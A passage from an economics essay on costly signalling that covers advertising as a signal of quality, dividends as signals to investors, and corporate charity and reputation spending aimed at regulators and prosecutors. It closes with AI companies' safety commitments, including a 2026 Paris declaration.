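Repeat business is worth something only if the seller survives to receive it. In the first example, a new customer was worth 5 + 18 to the good seller and 5 + 4 to the bad one. If each has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving until customers return, these values fall to 14 and 7. If the chance is 10 per cent, they fall to 6.8 and 5.4. The smallest separating campaign then costs less, but the gap between the sellers almost disappears, so a campaign can convey little information about quality.

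Lai and Ng added the risk of failure to the Milgrom–Roberts model and found that this risk can also make the signal more expensive. In one of their numerical examples, scaled up here by 100, customers value the product at between 0 and 100. The good product satisfies everyone, while the bad one satisfies 60 per cent of customers and costs 50 to make. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, the good seller's risk of failing before customers return rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and the bad seller's from 60 to 70 per cent. The table gives amounts per potential customer, with the bad seller's profits calculated from the paper's formulas.

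| Cost of making the good product | Risk of failure | Bad seller's profit if taken for good | Bad seller's profit if known to be bad | Advertising the good seller needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Lower | 7.6 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 52 | Higher | 7.3 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 | Lower | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 60 | Higher | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The good seller has to spend as much on advertising as the bad seller would gain by pretending to be good, which is the bad seller's profit from pretending minus its honest profit. A higher risk of failure always lowers the honest profit, so the bad seller has less to lose by pretending. When the good product costs 52, the profit from pretending falls by even more, so the good seller can advertise slightly less. When it costs 60, the good seller lowers its price a little in response to the risk. This makes the good seller more attractive to copy, so it has to advertise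 about a tenth more, and it then spends two thirds of its profit on advertising.

Lai and Ng assume that advertising has no effect on a company's chance of survival, but a company that spends two thirds of its profit on advertising has smaller reserves for a bad year. Advertising that relies on the company's survival to work as a signal could therefore make survival less likely in risky markets, where reserves are most useful.

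They use the model to explain why studies disagree about whether competition increases advertising. Beer companies, for example, advertised more per person in places where a 2008 merger had reduced competition. But the model allows competition to either raise or lower advertising, so almost any such finding would fit it. Their more useful prediction, which nobody seems to have tested, is that competition is more likely to raise advertising in industries where quality adds more to production costs.

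### Advertising that raises demand

Much advertising tells people that a product exists, reminds them to buy it or makes it more appealing. This advertising isn't burned money, because it would be profitable even if everyone already knew how good the product was. In 1954, Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published a rule for finding the most profitable amount of it.

Suppose a company spends a share a of its sales revenue on advertising, and that 1 per cent more advertising raises sales by ε_A per cent. On revenue of 100, the extra advertising costs 0.01a × 100 = a. It adds ε_A to revenue, of which the company keeps its profit margin m, the part of the price left after production costs. Advertising more is worthwhile until the two are equal, so the best share is a = mε_A. A company that sets its price to maximise profit has a margin of 1/ε_P, where ε_P is the percentage of sales it loses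 when it raises its price by 1 per cent. The rule is therefore

advertising ÷ sales = ε_A/ε_P

If 1 per cent more advertising raises sales by 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent price rise loses 2.5 per cent of sales, the company should spend 4 per cent of its revenue on advertising (0.1 divided by 2.5). Advertising that is purely burned money does not raise sales once buyers know the product's quality, so the recommended share is zero. Only spending above the recommended share needs an explanation such as signalling, rivalry or error.

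Bagwell describes a study of 41 consumer-goods industries in which William Comanor and Thomas Wilson found higher profits where companies spent more of their revenue on advertising. The Dorfman–Steiner rule could explain this pattern even if the advertising contributed little to the profits, because it implies that companies whose customers care little about price have large margins and should therefore advertise heavily.

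### Do buyers treat advertising as a signal?

If advertising signals quality, heavily advertised products should tend to be better. Across 196 product categories, Richard Caves and David Greene found no general link between advertising and the quality rankings in *Consumer Reports*, although they did find one for innovative goods. For 178 brands of running shoe, the link became much stronger after a magazine published its ratings, probably because highly rated brands then had good ratings to advertise. Bagwell concludes that such studies do not strongly support a systematic link. Kirmani and Rao, in *No Pain, No Gain*, cite some of the same work but see general support for signalling.

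This disagreement is hard to settle because the theory doesn't always predict a link between advertising and quality. It applies best to new products, and sellers can signal quality through price instead. Researchers can also interpret the same study differently. Ignatius Horstmann and Glenn MacDonald followed compact disc players from 1983 to 1992 and found that prices fell as a product aged, while advertising first rose and then fell. Linnemer counts this as support for advertising as a signal, but Lai and Ng report that Horstmann and MacDonald themselves doubted that signalling explained the pattern.

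Laboratory experiments show that people can draw Nelson's conclusion that heavy advertising signals quality. Participants took higher advertising spending as a sign of the maker's confidence, but when the spending seemed excessive, they suspected that the company was desperate. Kirmani and Rao add that consumers do not seem to reason this way without prompting.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair, published in 2020 as *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* They randomly assigned about 200,000 users of a restaurant search app in 13 Asian cities to see the same paid listings either with or without a label identifying them as advertisements. The label changed only whether users knew that the restaurant had paid, and it raised calls to the advertised restaurants by 77 per cent.

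The label had a larger effect when people were searching outside their usual city and when a restaurant had few ratings. Diners know least in these cases, so a signal should help most, which suggests the label did more than catch the eye. The signal also seems to have been fairly honest, since higher-rated restaurants advertised more, and those that advertised during the experiment had better ratings two years later. AI shopping agents may respond to a sponsored label differently from these human diners. The experiment also didn't show users how much each restaurant had paid, so it is better evidence that people trust advertisers than that they trust them more for spending more.

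### Overspending and market selection

Signalling through advertising can't be profitable for a company whose advertising costs more than it brings in, and this appears to be true of many companies. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. One of its methods compared sales in neighbouring areas on either side of a boundary between two television markets, because people there see different amounts of advertising but are otherwise alike.

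For the median brand, 1 per cent more advertising raised sales by about 0.014 per cent, and two thirds of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If such a brand keeps 30 per cent of its revenue after production costs, its most profitable television budget under the Dorfman–Steiner rule is about 0.4 per cent of revenue. More than 80 per cent of the brands would have earned more by advertising a little less. Only about a third earned more than they would have with no advertising.

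These figures could understate the value of advertising as a signal. If shoppers everywhere know that a brand advertises heavily, its reputation may raise sales equally on both sides of a boundary, and a local comparison would miss the effect. But most of these brands were familiar groceries that shoppers had already tried, and Nelson's argument gives firms little reason to spend money signalling the quality of such products. The profit calculations also rely on assumed margins, although a brand whose sales hardly respond to advertising would lose money on it at any plausible margin.

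Leaner rivals haven't driven out the many brands that overspend on advertising, largely because the waste slows growth only slightly. Suppose a company whose annual sales equal its assets could grow at 10 per cent a year, but wastes 0.5 per cent of its revenue on advertising and so grows at 9.5 per cent. After ten years it is less than 5 per cent smaller than an otherwise identical rival that wastes nothing, and after 50 years about 20 per cent smaller. One successful product or one bad year can easily make a bigger difference.

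Selection is weaker still when rivals also overspend. As Alchian argued, a company only has to do better than its actual competitors, and if four fifths of them overspend, few are growing faster by avoiding the mistake. Companies also learn slowly, because an effect as small as 0.014 per cent is hard to see in a single brand's sales, and a manager who cuts the budget takes the blame if sales happen to fall.

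Compounding still removes waste of this size in the long run, but it takes decades, and by then the products and managers will have changed. Larger waste would be removed much faster. A company that wasted a fifth of its income would be about 17 per cent smaller than its rival after ten years. The survival of heavy advertisers is therefore weak evidence that their advertising works, especially when it takes only a small part of their income.

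## Dividends as a signal to investors

A dividend buys a company nothing, whereas advertising can at least bring in customers. The company hands cash to its shareholders in proportion to the shares they own, and can't spend that cash on machines, staff or research. This expenditure is visible, but it wastes much less than burning money does, because the shareholders receive the cash as income and can invest it elsewhere.

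### When payout makes no difference

Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani's 1961 paper showed that, under ideal conditions, a company's dividends don't affect its value. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood*, the paper made much the same point as their 1958 theorem that a company's value doesn't depend on how it raises money, just as cutting a pizza into more slices doesn't make it bigger.

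Suppose a company has 10 in cash and will be worth 100 once it has bought a new machine for 10. If it spends the cash on the machine, its shareholders own a company worth 100. If it pays out the cash as a dividend instead, it can raise 10 by selling new shares and buy the machine with that. The new investors then own a tenth of the company. The old shareholders own the other nine tenths, worth 90, and have 10 in cash, so they have 100 either way.

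The company also grows just as fast if it pays the dividend, because the money from selling new shares replaces the cash. The compounding argument in the first section depends on an agent being unable to replace what it spends in this way. A dividend slows a company's growth only if it can't replace the money or has to pay too much to raise it.

Miller and Modigliani assumed that there are no taxes or fees, that the company makes the same investments whatever it pays out, and that investors know what it is worth. Without the last assumption, a sound company that investors underrate has to sell its shares for less than they are worth. Its managers then have a reason to correct investors' opinion, and a dividend can help if it would be too costly for a weak company to copy.

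### A promise that is costly to keep

Sudipto Bhattacharya proposed in 1979 that keeping a promised dividend would cost a weak company more than a strong one. Brown (1997), in *Imperfect Information, Dividend Policy, and “the Bird in the Hand” Fallacy*, summarises the model's assumptions. Investors can't see a company's prospects, and plan to sell their shares within the company's lifetime. They pay more tax on dividends than on capital gains, the profits from selling shares. A company that earns less than its promised dividend must also pay to raise the rest.

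Suppose a sound company has a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 10 per cent chance of earning 20, while a weak company has a 60 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 40 per cent chance of earning 20. Each considers promising a dividend of 60, which would cost its shareholders an extra 20 per cent in tax. A company that earned only 20 would have to raise the other 40 in a hurry, at a cost of 25 per cent, or 10.

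| Expected cost of promising 60 | Sound company | Weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax | 12 | 12 |
| Covering a shortfall | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 16 |

If being seen as sound is worth 15 to either company's shareholders, only the sound company gains by promising the dividend. Tax is most of the cost, but both companies pay the same amount, so their costs differ only because of the shortfall cost.

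Each additional unit of promised dividend costs a company the extra tax on it, plus the cost of emergency money multiplied by the chance of needing it. For dividends above 20, this cost is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.225 for the sound company and 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3 for the weak one. A higher tax raises both figures, so a smaller dividend is enough to deter the weak company. Brown also reports that payouts in the model are larger when investors plan to sell sooner.

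In a 1985 model by Kose John and Joseph Williams, the cost of the signal is simply the higher tax on dividends.

### Giving up a profitable project

Merton Miller and Kevin Rock described a different cost in 1985. In their model, investors can't see how much a company has just earned, and a company that wants to look successful pays out cash it should have invested.

Suppose a sound company has earned 100 and a weak one 80. Each can invest in two projects. The first costs 40 and will bring in 60, and the second costs 20 and will bring in 26. If investors knew each company's earnings, both companies would invest 60 and pay out the rest. But half of each company's shareholders are about to sell, before investors learn the true earnings. The managers therefore give equal weight to the current price and the true value, both including the dividend.

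| Company and dividend | Left to invest | Projects bring in | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, pays 40 | 60 | 86 | 126 |
| Sound, pays 60 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Weak, pays 20 | 60 | 86 | 106 |
| Weak, pays 40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Weak, pays 60 | 20 | 26 | 86 |

If investors assumed that any company paying a dividend of 40 was sound, the weak company would pay 40 too. It would lose the profit of 6 on its second project, but investors would value it at 126. The average of 126 and its true value of 100 is 113, which is more than the 106 it gets by being honest.

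The sound company can prevent this by paying a dividend of 60. To match it, the weak company would have to give up its first project, which would reduce its true value to 86. Even if investors then valued it at 120, the average of the two values would be only 103, so it pays 20 and reveals that it is weak. By paying 60, the sound company gets an average of 120. If it kept both projects and paid only 20, investors would value it at 106, and the average of that and its true value of 126 would be 116. It therefore gives up a project that would have earned it 6, solely so that investors can distinguish it from the weak company.

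The company can't pay a dividend of 60 and then sell new shares to fund the second project, because investors are convinced by the cash that has left the company minus any new money it has raised.

The shareholders who sell receive 60 between them, compared with 53 if investors had thought the company was weak. Those who stay end up with 60 instead of 63. The company also has less to grow with, because its projects bring in 60 instead of 86. Signalling in this model raises the price for departing shareholders at the expense of remaining ones, and it does not increase the company's later growth.

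### Prices and profits after a dividend change

Share prices respond to changes in dividends. *Do Dividends Convey Information About Future Earnings?* (Ham, Kaplan and Leary, 2018) examined the quarterly dividends that companies on US exchanges declared between 1972 and 2015. Companies kept the dividend the same 85 per cent of the time, raised it 14 per cent of the time and cut it 1 per cent of the time. The average increase was 18.8 per cent, and the share price rose by 0.9 per cent around the announcement. The average cut was 49.2 per cent, and the price fell by 3.3 per cent.

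These reactions fit the signalling models but don't prove them. Bernheim and Wantz (1992) point out in *A Tax-Based Test of the Dividend Signaling Hypothesis* that investors may welcome a dividend because it conveys good news or because they value the dividend itself.

If dividends signal higher profits, profits should rise after a company raises its dividend. Shlomo Benartzi, Roni Michaely and Richard Thaler tested this in 1997, and their study became the best-known evidence against signalling. Dividend changes matched changes in earnings in the same year and earlier years. But dividend increases had no relation to earnings growth in later years, and earnings rose after cuts. Nissim and Ziv (2001), in *Dividend Changes and Future Profitability*, found that dividend changes did predict earnings changes for two years. Later researchers argued that this result depended on how Nissim and Ziv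 adjusted for the tendency of unusual earnings to return to normal.

Ham and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the periods over which earnings are compared. Most earlier studies compared calendar or financial years, so the starting year already included much of the improvement that followed the dividend increase. Suppose a company earns 10 a quarter, raises its dividend in March, and earns 12 a quarter from April onwards. Its earnings rise from 46 in that calendar year to 48 in the next, an increase of only about 4 per cent. But they rise from 40 in the four quarters before the announcement to 48 in the four quarters after it, an increase of 20 per cent.

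When Ham and colleagues compared earnings before and after each announcement, dividend changes predicted earnings for at least three years. A 20 per cent increase in the dividend was followed by extra earnings of about 0.5 per cent of the company's market value in the first year, or roughly a twentieth of what such a company normally earns. About 70 per cent of that gain remained in the second and third years. The effect almost disappeared when they applied the older method to the same data, which suggests that the earlier studies missed it because of their timing.

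This evidence shows that dividends carry information, but not that their cost makes them believable. A company may pay out more only because it has started to earn more, and investors can then treat its dividend as a cue to its earnings.

### What managers say

Brav, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Payout policy in the 21st century*, surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed another 23. Eighty per cent of those surveyed believed that dividend decisions convey information to investors. Very few said they paid dividends for the reasons given in signalling models.

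| Reason for paying dividends | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| To show that the company can bear costs | 4.4% |
| To show that it could afford outside capital if needed (Bhattacharya) | 17.9% |
| To show that its shares are worth buying despite the tax (John and Williams) | 16.6% |
| To show that it can pass up profitable investments (Miller and Rock) | 9.0% |

The first reason had the least support of any statement about dividends in the survey. Growing companies, which have the most to explain to investors, supported the other three even less than companies in general did. In interviews, executives said investors learn most from earnings reports and direct conversations, and one described payout policy as only a "punctuation mark" at the end of the sentence.

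Signalling doesn't require intent, as Alchian's travellers on the road out of Chicago illustrate. Brav and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and their other findings strengthen it. Managers said they would pass up some profitable projects before cutting the dividend, and 65 per cent of dividend payers would raise outside money first. Managers therefore treat a dividend as an expensive promise, much as Bhattacharya assumed, even though they don't see the expense as its purpose. The survey is strong evidence against deliberate signalling but much weaker evidence against signalling produced by custom or competition.

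A dividend might also work as a signal without wasting anything. Baker, Mendel and Wurgler, in *Dividends as Reference Points*, assume that investors compare each dividend with the last one, and that a cut hurts them more than an equal rise pleases them. A company that raises its dividend risks disappointing them later, so only a company confident of its earnings will do it. Strong companies take this risk but usually don't have to cut the dividend.

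To test this idea, Baker and colleagues looked at companies that had paid the same dividend for several years, which should fix the amount in investors' minds. When such a company changed its dividend, the difference between investors' reactions to cuts and to increases was larger than usual. For foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, the reference point was the dividend in the foreign currency, even though American investors receive dollars. Neither result would be expected if investors cared only about the money a company pays out.

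### Safer profits

Dividends may signal to investors how steady a company's profits will be. In *Signaling Safety*, Michaely, Rossi and Weber (2020) used share returns to estimate the news investors received about a company's future cash flow. They compared the volatility of that news in the five years before a dividend change with its volatility in the five years after. The table shows the average change.

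| Event | Change in cash-flow volatility |
|---|---|
| Company starts paying dividends | −20% |
| Company raises its dividend | −15% |
| Company cuts its dividend | +7% |
| Company stops paying dividends | +6% |

Larger dividend changes came with larger changes in volatility and share price. Volatility also fell 15 per cent after companies announced plans to buy back shares, the other main way of returning cash to shareholders.

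Their explanation adapts the Miller–Rock model. Suppose one company always earns 100, while another earns either 60 or 140 with equal probability. Each can invest 60 in a project that makes a profit of 10, and neither can borrow. If both promise a dividend of 40 before they know their earnings, the steady company always has enough left for the project. Half the time the volatile one doesn't, and it misses the profit of 10, which is an average loss of 5. So it will make the promise only if being taken for steady is worth more than 5. The steady company loses nothing here, but in the full model even safe companies give up some investment.

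Michaely and colleagues found no change in the average level of cash flow after a dividend change, which conflicts with what Ham and colleagues found. The first study inferred cash flow from share returns, while the second used reported earnings. Profits could become both higher and less volatile, so the finding about volatility doesn't depend on which study is right about the level.

### Cash that managers would waste

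Frank Easterbrook and Michael Jensen offered a rival explanation in the 1980s. Managers who have more cash than good projects may spend it on bad ones, and a dividend gives that cash to shareholders instead. If a company has 30 to spare and its managers would spend it on a takeover worth only 20, paying out the 30 makes shareholders 10 better off. The share price should rise when the company announces the dividend, even if its managers know nothing that investors don't.

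Economists call this the free-cash-flow explanation. It predicts the largest price rises at companies that invest too much. Larry Lang and Robert Litzenberger tested this in 1989 using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A low Q suggests that the company has invested in projects worth less than they cost. Share prices responded more strongly to dividends at companies with a low Q, which favours the free-cash-flow explanation.

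Taxes provide another test. Suppose a company must bear a tax cost of 12 to convince investors that it is sound, and doing so raises its value by 24, a net gain of 12. It needs a dividend of 60 at a tax rate of 20 per cent but only 30 at 40 per cent, so each unit of dividend raises the share price by twice as much at the higher rate. Under the rival explanation, each unit is valuable because managers can no longer waste it, and a higher tax reduces what shareholders gain. The last row of the table assumes that keeping one unit from managers is worth 0.50.

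| Price rise per unit of dividend | Tax of 20% | Tax of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 12/60 = 0.20 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| Free cash flow | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |

Bernheim and Wantz found evidence for signalling in how American share prices responded to dividends under different tax rules. The response per dollar of dividend was larger when taxes were higher. It was also larger at companies with poor credit ratings, for which paying out cash is presumably more expensive.

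A related test gave a less convincing result. In *Optimal Money Burning*, Bernheim and Redding (1996) asked why a company that wanted to signal its strength by burning money would pay dividends rather than, for example, donate to charity. Managers may enjoy giving to charity, so a donation can reflect their tastes instead of the company's strength, whereas investors know what a dividend costs them in tax. If this is right, a higher tax should lead more companies to pay dividends, and they found this pattern in American data.

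When the United States cut its dividend tax in 2003, about 6 per cent of the companies that had paid no dividends started to pay them by early 2004, according to research that Brav and colleagues cite. Signalling theory predicts the opposite. Dividends had begun to rise before the tax cut, so the cut may not explain the whole increase, but the episode does not support the theory.

In the volatility study, the fall in volatility per dollar of dividend was 25 per cent larger at companies with low current earnings. Such companies sacrifice more investment to pay a dividend, so signalling theory predicts that investors should learn more from their dividends. They also have less spare cash for managers to waste, so the free-cash-flow explanation gives no obvious reason for the difference.

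Managers reject both theories. Almost 87 per cent told Brav and colleagues that the discipline imposed by dividends was not an important factor in setting them. But managers might not admit to needing discipline, and some of those interviewed conceded that spare money could "burn a hole in our pocket".

In a 2009 review of this literature, Harry DeAngelo and colleagues concluded that signalling motives have "at best minor influence on payout policy". Michaely, Rossi and Weber (2018), in *The Information Content of Dividends*, trace this conclusion to findings that dividends did not seem to predict later profits and that mature, safe companies paid most dividends, even though young, risky ones had more need to prove themselves.

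Later research has weakened both grounds. Ham and colleagues found that changes in dividends do predict changes in profits, and if dividends signal safety, safe companies should be the ones paying them. The verdict still seems right about managers' motives but is less secure about what investors learn. The free-cash-flow explanation probably accounts for part of the price reaction, since it and the signalling explanation can both be true.

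### Does payout make capital cheaper?

A dividend can raise a company's later growth only if it attracts enough extra capital, or lowers the cost of capital enough, to make up for the money paid out. The company from the first section has 100 of its own money and 100 of debt, earns 10 per cent on both and pays 8 per cent interest, which leaves it 12 a year. If it pays out 40 per cent of that, it reinvests only 7.2. Even if the dividend led lenders to charge no interest, the company would have 20, pay out 8 and reinvest 12, the same as with no dividend and 8 per cent interest. With a payout of 10 per cent, it would still reinvest 12 if the dividend lowered the interest rate from 8 to about 6.7 per cent.

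Lenders seem more likely to see a dividend as a bad sign, since it removes money that could have repaid them. Some of the executives Brav and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to raise dividends if that would lower their credit rating, and a few would consider cutting dividends to protect it. Companies may also hoard cash partly to convince rating agencies that they can survive a bad spell, so keeping the money may be a better signal to lenders than paying it out.

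Shareholders don't appear to supply cheaper capital either. Michaely and colleagues found that the return investors require did not change significantly after dividend changes or share buyback announcements.

The rise in the share price helps a company only when it sells new shares. Suppose a company pays 2 per cent of its market value in dividends each year and raises the dividend by the average 18.8 per cent. The increase costs it about 0.38 per cent of its value a year. If its shares sell for 0.9 per cent more as a result, it would have to issue new shares worth about 42 per cent of its value every year to recover that cost. Very few established companies issue that many.

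Cash can also be worth more than its face value to a company that investors undervalue. In *Stock Issues and Investment Policy When Firms Have Information*, Myers and Majluf consider a company that has to sell shares to pay for a good project. For example, the existing business might be worth 100 when investors think it is worth 50, and the project might cost 50 and be worth 60. Investors would want about 45 per cent of the company for their 50, because they expect the whole company to be worth 110. The old shareholders would then own 55 per cent of a company that is really worth 160, or about 87, so they do better to drop the project and keep their 100. If the company had 50 of its own cash, it could take the project and gain 10. A sound company that pays out its cash therefore risks losing such projects, unless the dividend corrects investors' opinion before it needs to sell shares.

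Ham and colleagues found that companies invest more after raising their dividends, but this is weak evidence that the dividend helped, because an improvement in business could easily lead to both. Managers told Brav and colleagues that they consider raising the dividend only after meeting their investment needs, so a typical increase probably displaces little investment. The damage comes in bad years, when a company borrows or gives up projects to maintain its existing dividend.

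Many companies do not send this signal. Brav and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of American listed companies paying dividends had fallen since the late 1970s, reaching about 17 per cent in 2000. In their own survey, more than three quarters of the companies that didn't pay dividends said they might never start. If paying dividends gave companies much cheaper capital, more of those competing for it would do so.

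Dividends therefore seem to inform investors without making the companies that pay them grow faster, but they may still leave the companies' owners richer. If a company would have earned 2 per cent on its spare cash and its owners can earn 10 per cent elsewhere, paying out the cash makes the owners' wealth grow faster, even though the company ends up smaller.

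## Spending to win regulators' goodwill

Regulators and prosecutors can fine a company, refuse it a licence or delay its new plant. To decide well, they need to know things they can't observe, such as how hard the company looks for its own offences and whether it will keep its promises once it has its licence. They often depend on the company to tell them. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) covers 131 American cases of foreign bribery, and in 62 per cent of them the company had reported the bribes itself.

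Sanctions in these cases averaged 22 million dollars, and the largest fines for foreign bribery can reach billions. A company that expects such a penalty could gain by spending a few million on a reputation for decency, if officials respond to it. Whether they should respond depends on how costly the same spending would be for a company that did not intend to behave well.

### Four kinds of costly commitment

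In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can tie their hands by committing in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that tied hands and sunk costs differ in when the cost comes and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Leaders who tie their hands bear a cost later, and only if they break their word, while a sunk cost comes at once whatever they do. The other two combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. An instalment cost comes later whatever the sender does, like the cost of running a military base in an allied country. A reducible cost comes at once, but the sender can offset it by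 keeping its word. For instance, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them up front, but they reduce the cost of a war if it has to fight one.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table combines some of their examples with invented costs for a company that promises to be careful in return for a permit worth 10.

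| Commitment | Example | When the company pays | Cost if it keeps its promise | Cost if it breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Publicly promising to test models | Later | 0 | 12 |
| Sunk cost | Building test facilities | Now | 12 | 12 |
| Instalment cost | Continuing verification of AI systems | Later | 12 | 12, or less if it stops paying |
| Reducible cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret | Now | 0 | 12 |

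With tied hands or a reducible cost, a company gains 10 if it keeps its promise and loses 2 if it breaks it, so only a company that expects to keep its promise would make the commitment. A sunk cost would deter both kinds of company at 12 and neither at 8. Like burned money in advertising, it can distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if the careful ones have more to gain. Instalments are an even weaker signal if a careless company can stop paying once it has its permit.

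A tied-hands signal costs an honest company nothing, but it requires somebody to notice a broken promise and punish it. A reducible cost can sometimes work without anyone to punish the company, because the company pays up front and can recover the money only through its own later conduct.

Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds by asking 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. Each person read about one kind of commitment, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

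| Commitment | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover it. For the other three kinds of cost, a low cost was no better than none, perhaps because it suggested that the country was unwilling to pay a high one. The difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant for instalments.

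Comparisons between the kinds are less reliable. The first column gives scores for commitments that cost nothing, which are all the same however an experimenter describes them. Those scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have influenced people. Reducible costs showed the largest rise partly because they started from the lowest score. The participants were also members of the public judging threats, whereas a regulator usually has to judge a promise.

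### Lower sanctions for bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits American companies from bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors settle nearly all cases, and Hong and colleagues model the settlement as the midpoint between what prosecutors would expect to gain from a trial and what the company would expect to lose. For example, if prosecutors would expect to collect 12 million dollars after legal costs and the company would expect to lose 18 million, they would settle at 15 million. If the company's good reputation would make a jury more lenient, these figures might fall to 8 and 14 million, and the settlement to 11 million.

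Hong and colleagues measured companies' reputations using social responsibility scores from the research company KLD, which rated companies on about 60 indicators, including their charitable giving and their treatment of employees and the environment. The researchers compared each company's score with those of others in the same industry and year, using cases from 1989 to 2016. For a given amount of revenue from bribes, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a sanction about 30 per cent lower, or 6.6 million dollars less on average.

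High-scoring companies might pay less because their bribes were less serious in ways the case records don't show. To account for this, Hong and colleagues used differences in scores associated with the length of the legal code in each company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes tend to have higher scores, but state law hardly governs what a subsidiary does abroad, so these differences should be unrelated to the bribery. Using only these differences, they estimated that higher scores reduced sanctions by 65 per cent, or 14.3 million dollars.

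Both percentages are too high, because they come from reading logarithmic coefficients as percentage changes. The exact reductions are about 26 and 48 per cent, and a second version of the legal-code estimate gives 36 per cent. A weakness of the method is that companies in heavily regulated states may have more experienced lawyers, who could negotiate lower sanctions whatever the company's score. Still, there is fairly good evidence that prosecutors treat well-regarded companies more gently.

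The saving alone would not cover the cost of the reputation. The researchers drew their cases from a share index of about 3,000 companies, so a typical company in it had roughly a 1 in 640 chance of such a case in any year. Even at 14.3 million dollars a case, the expected saving is about 22,000 dollars a year. To earn KLD's mark for generous giving, a company had to donate more than 1.5 per cent of its pre-tax earnings, which is 4.5 million dollars a year for a company earning 300 million. The rest of the benefit would have to come from customers, employees or other officials.

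A company that bribes regularly has more to gain from leniency than one that doesn't. If its chance of prosecution is one in ten, its expected saving from leniency is 1.43 million dollars a year. The bad sender would therefore pay more than the good one to be well regarded, which is the opposite of what a sunk-cost signal requires.

### Charity that follows committee seats

In 2010, Walmart's charitable foundation gave $6,000 to a charity founded by Joe Baca, a member of the US House of Representatives. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was in a dispute with Visa and Mastercard over card fees. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) cite this example in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* and examine whether it is part of a pattern.

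The study covers grants that 324 foundations of large American companies made between 1998 and 2014. For each company and congressional district, it counts how many of the company's main lobbying issues came before the committees on which the district's representative sat. It then tracks the company's giving in that district as the representative gained or lost committee seats. Comparing grants within the same district rules out the explanation that a bank just gives more in New York, where it has many employees and where representatives often seek seats on financial committees.

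When the number of relevant issues rose by 1 per cent, the company's political action committee, which donates to candidates, gave 0.64 per cent more to the representative, and its foundation gave 0.04 per cent more to charities in the district. If all charitable giving were political, it should respond as strongly as campaign donations do. Because it responds about a sixteenth as strongly, Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3 per cent of it is political.

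Companies gave about 18 billion dollars to charity in 2014, so a political share of 6.3 per cent would be about 1.13 billion dollars, roughly two and a half times what political action committees gave to candidates in the 2013–14 election cycle. The estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value of charitable giving and campaign donations equally. If it raises the value of campaign donations twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 per cent.

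A charity with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar charity without one. This is evidence that companies try to win goodwill through their grants, but the study doesn't measure what they got in return, so it can't show whether they succeed.

### Signal, favour or halo

These results have three possible explanations. Spending may be an honest signal, because companies that behave well find it more worthwhile. It may pay for a favour. Or it may create a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait, such as a company's charity, improves people's opinion of an unrelated one, such as its honesty abroad.

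The committee-seat results best fit the explanation that companies give grants as favours to representatives. A representative could learn as much about a company's character from a grant in a neighbouring district, but can take credit with voters only for a grant in their own. Grants for education and human services, which voters are likely to notice, responded most to committee seats, while grants for health and the environment showed no clear response.

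The bribery results look more like a halo effect. Among the prosecuted companies, those with higher scores had earned no less from bribes and were no more likely to have reported themselves. Hong and colleagues also cite Cohen and Gurun, who found that companies facing a jury trial direct advertising and good works at the area where the jurors are likely to live. But the prosecuted companies had lower scores than companies in general, which may mean that high-scoring companies behave better or that prosecutors are less willing to bring cases against them.

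Companies' later conduct would help to show whether the score is an honest signal. If it is, companies that received leniency because of it should offend less often afterwards than low-scoring companies with similar cases. A favour or a halo effect would produce little difference. An experiment like Macchi's with Ugandan loan officers could then separate the favour from the halo by giving prosecutors the same case file with different charitable records attached. Officials who gain nothing from the charity have no favour to return, so any extra leniency from them must come from what they think of the company.

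Spending that gives a company an undeserved good reputation can keep working longer on officials than on lenders. Unlike a lender who trusts the wrong borrowers, a prosecutor who is too lenient with a well-regarded company loses nothing personally and may never learn of its next offence.

### AI companies' commitments in 2026

AI companies have used all of these approaches to win trust. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and six other companies bound themselves, though loosely, by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed it, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The signatories affirmed a "common responsibility" for building safe AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

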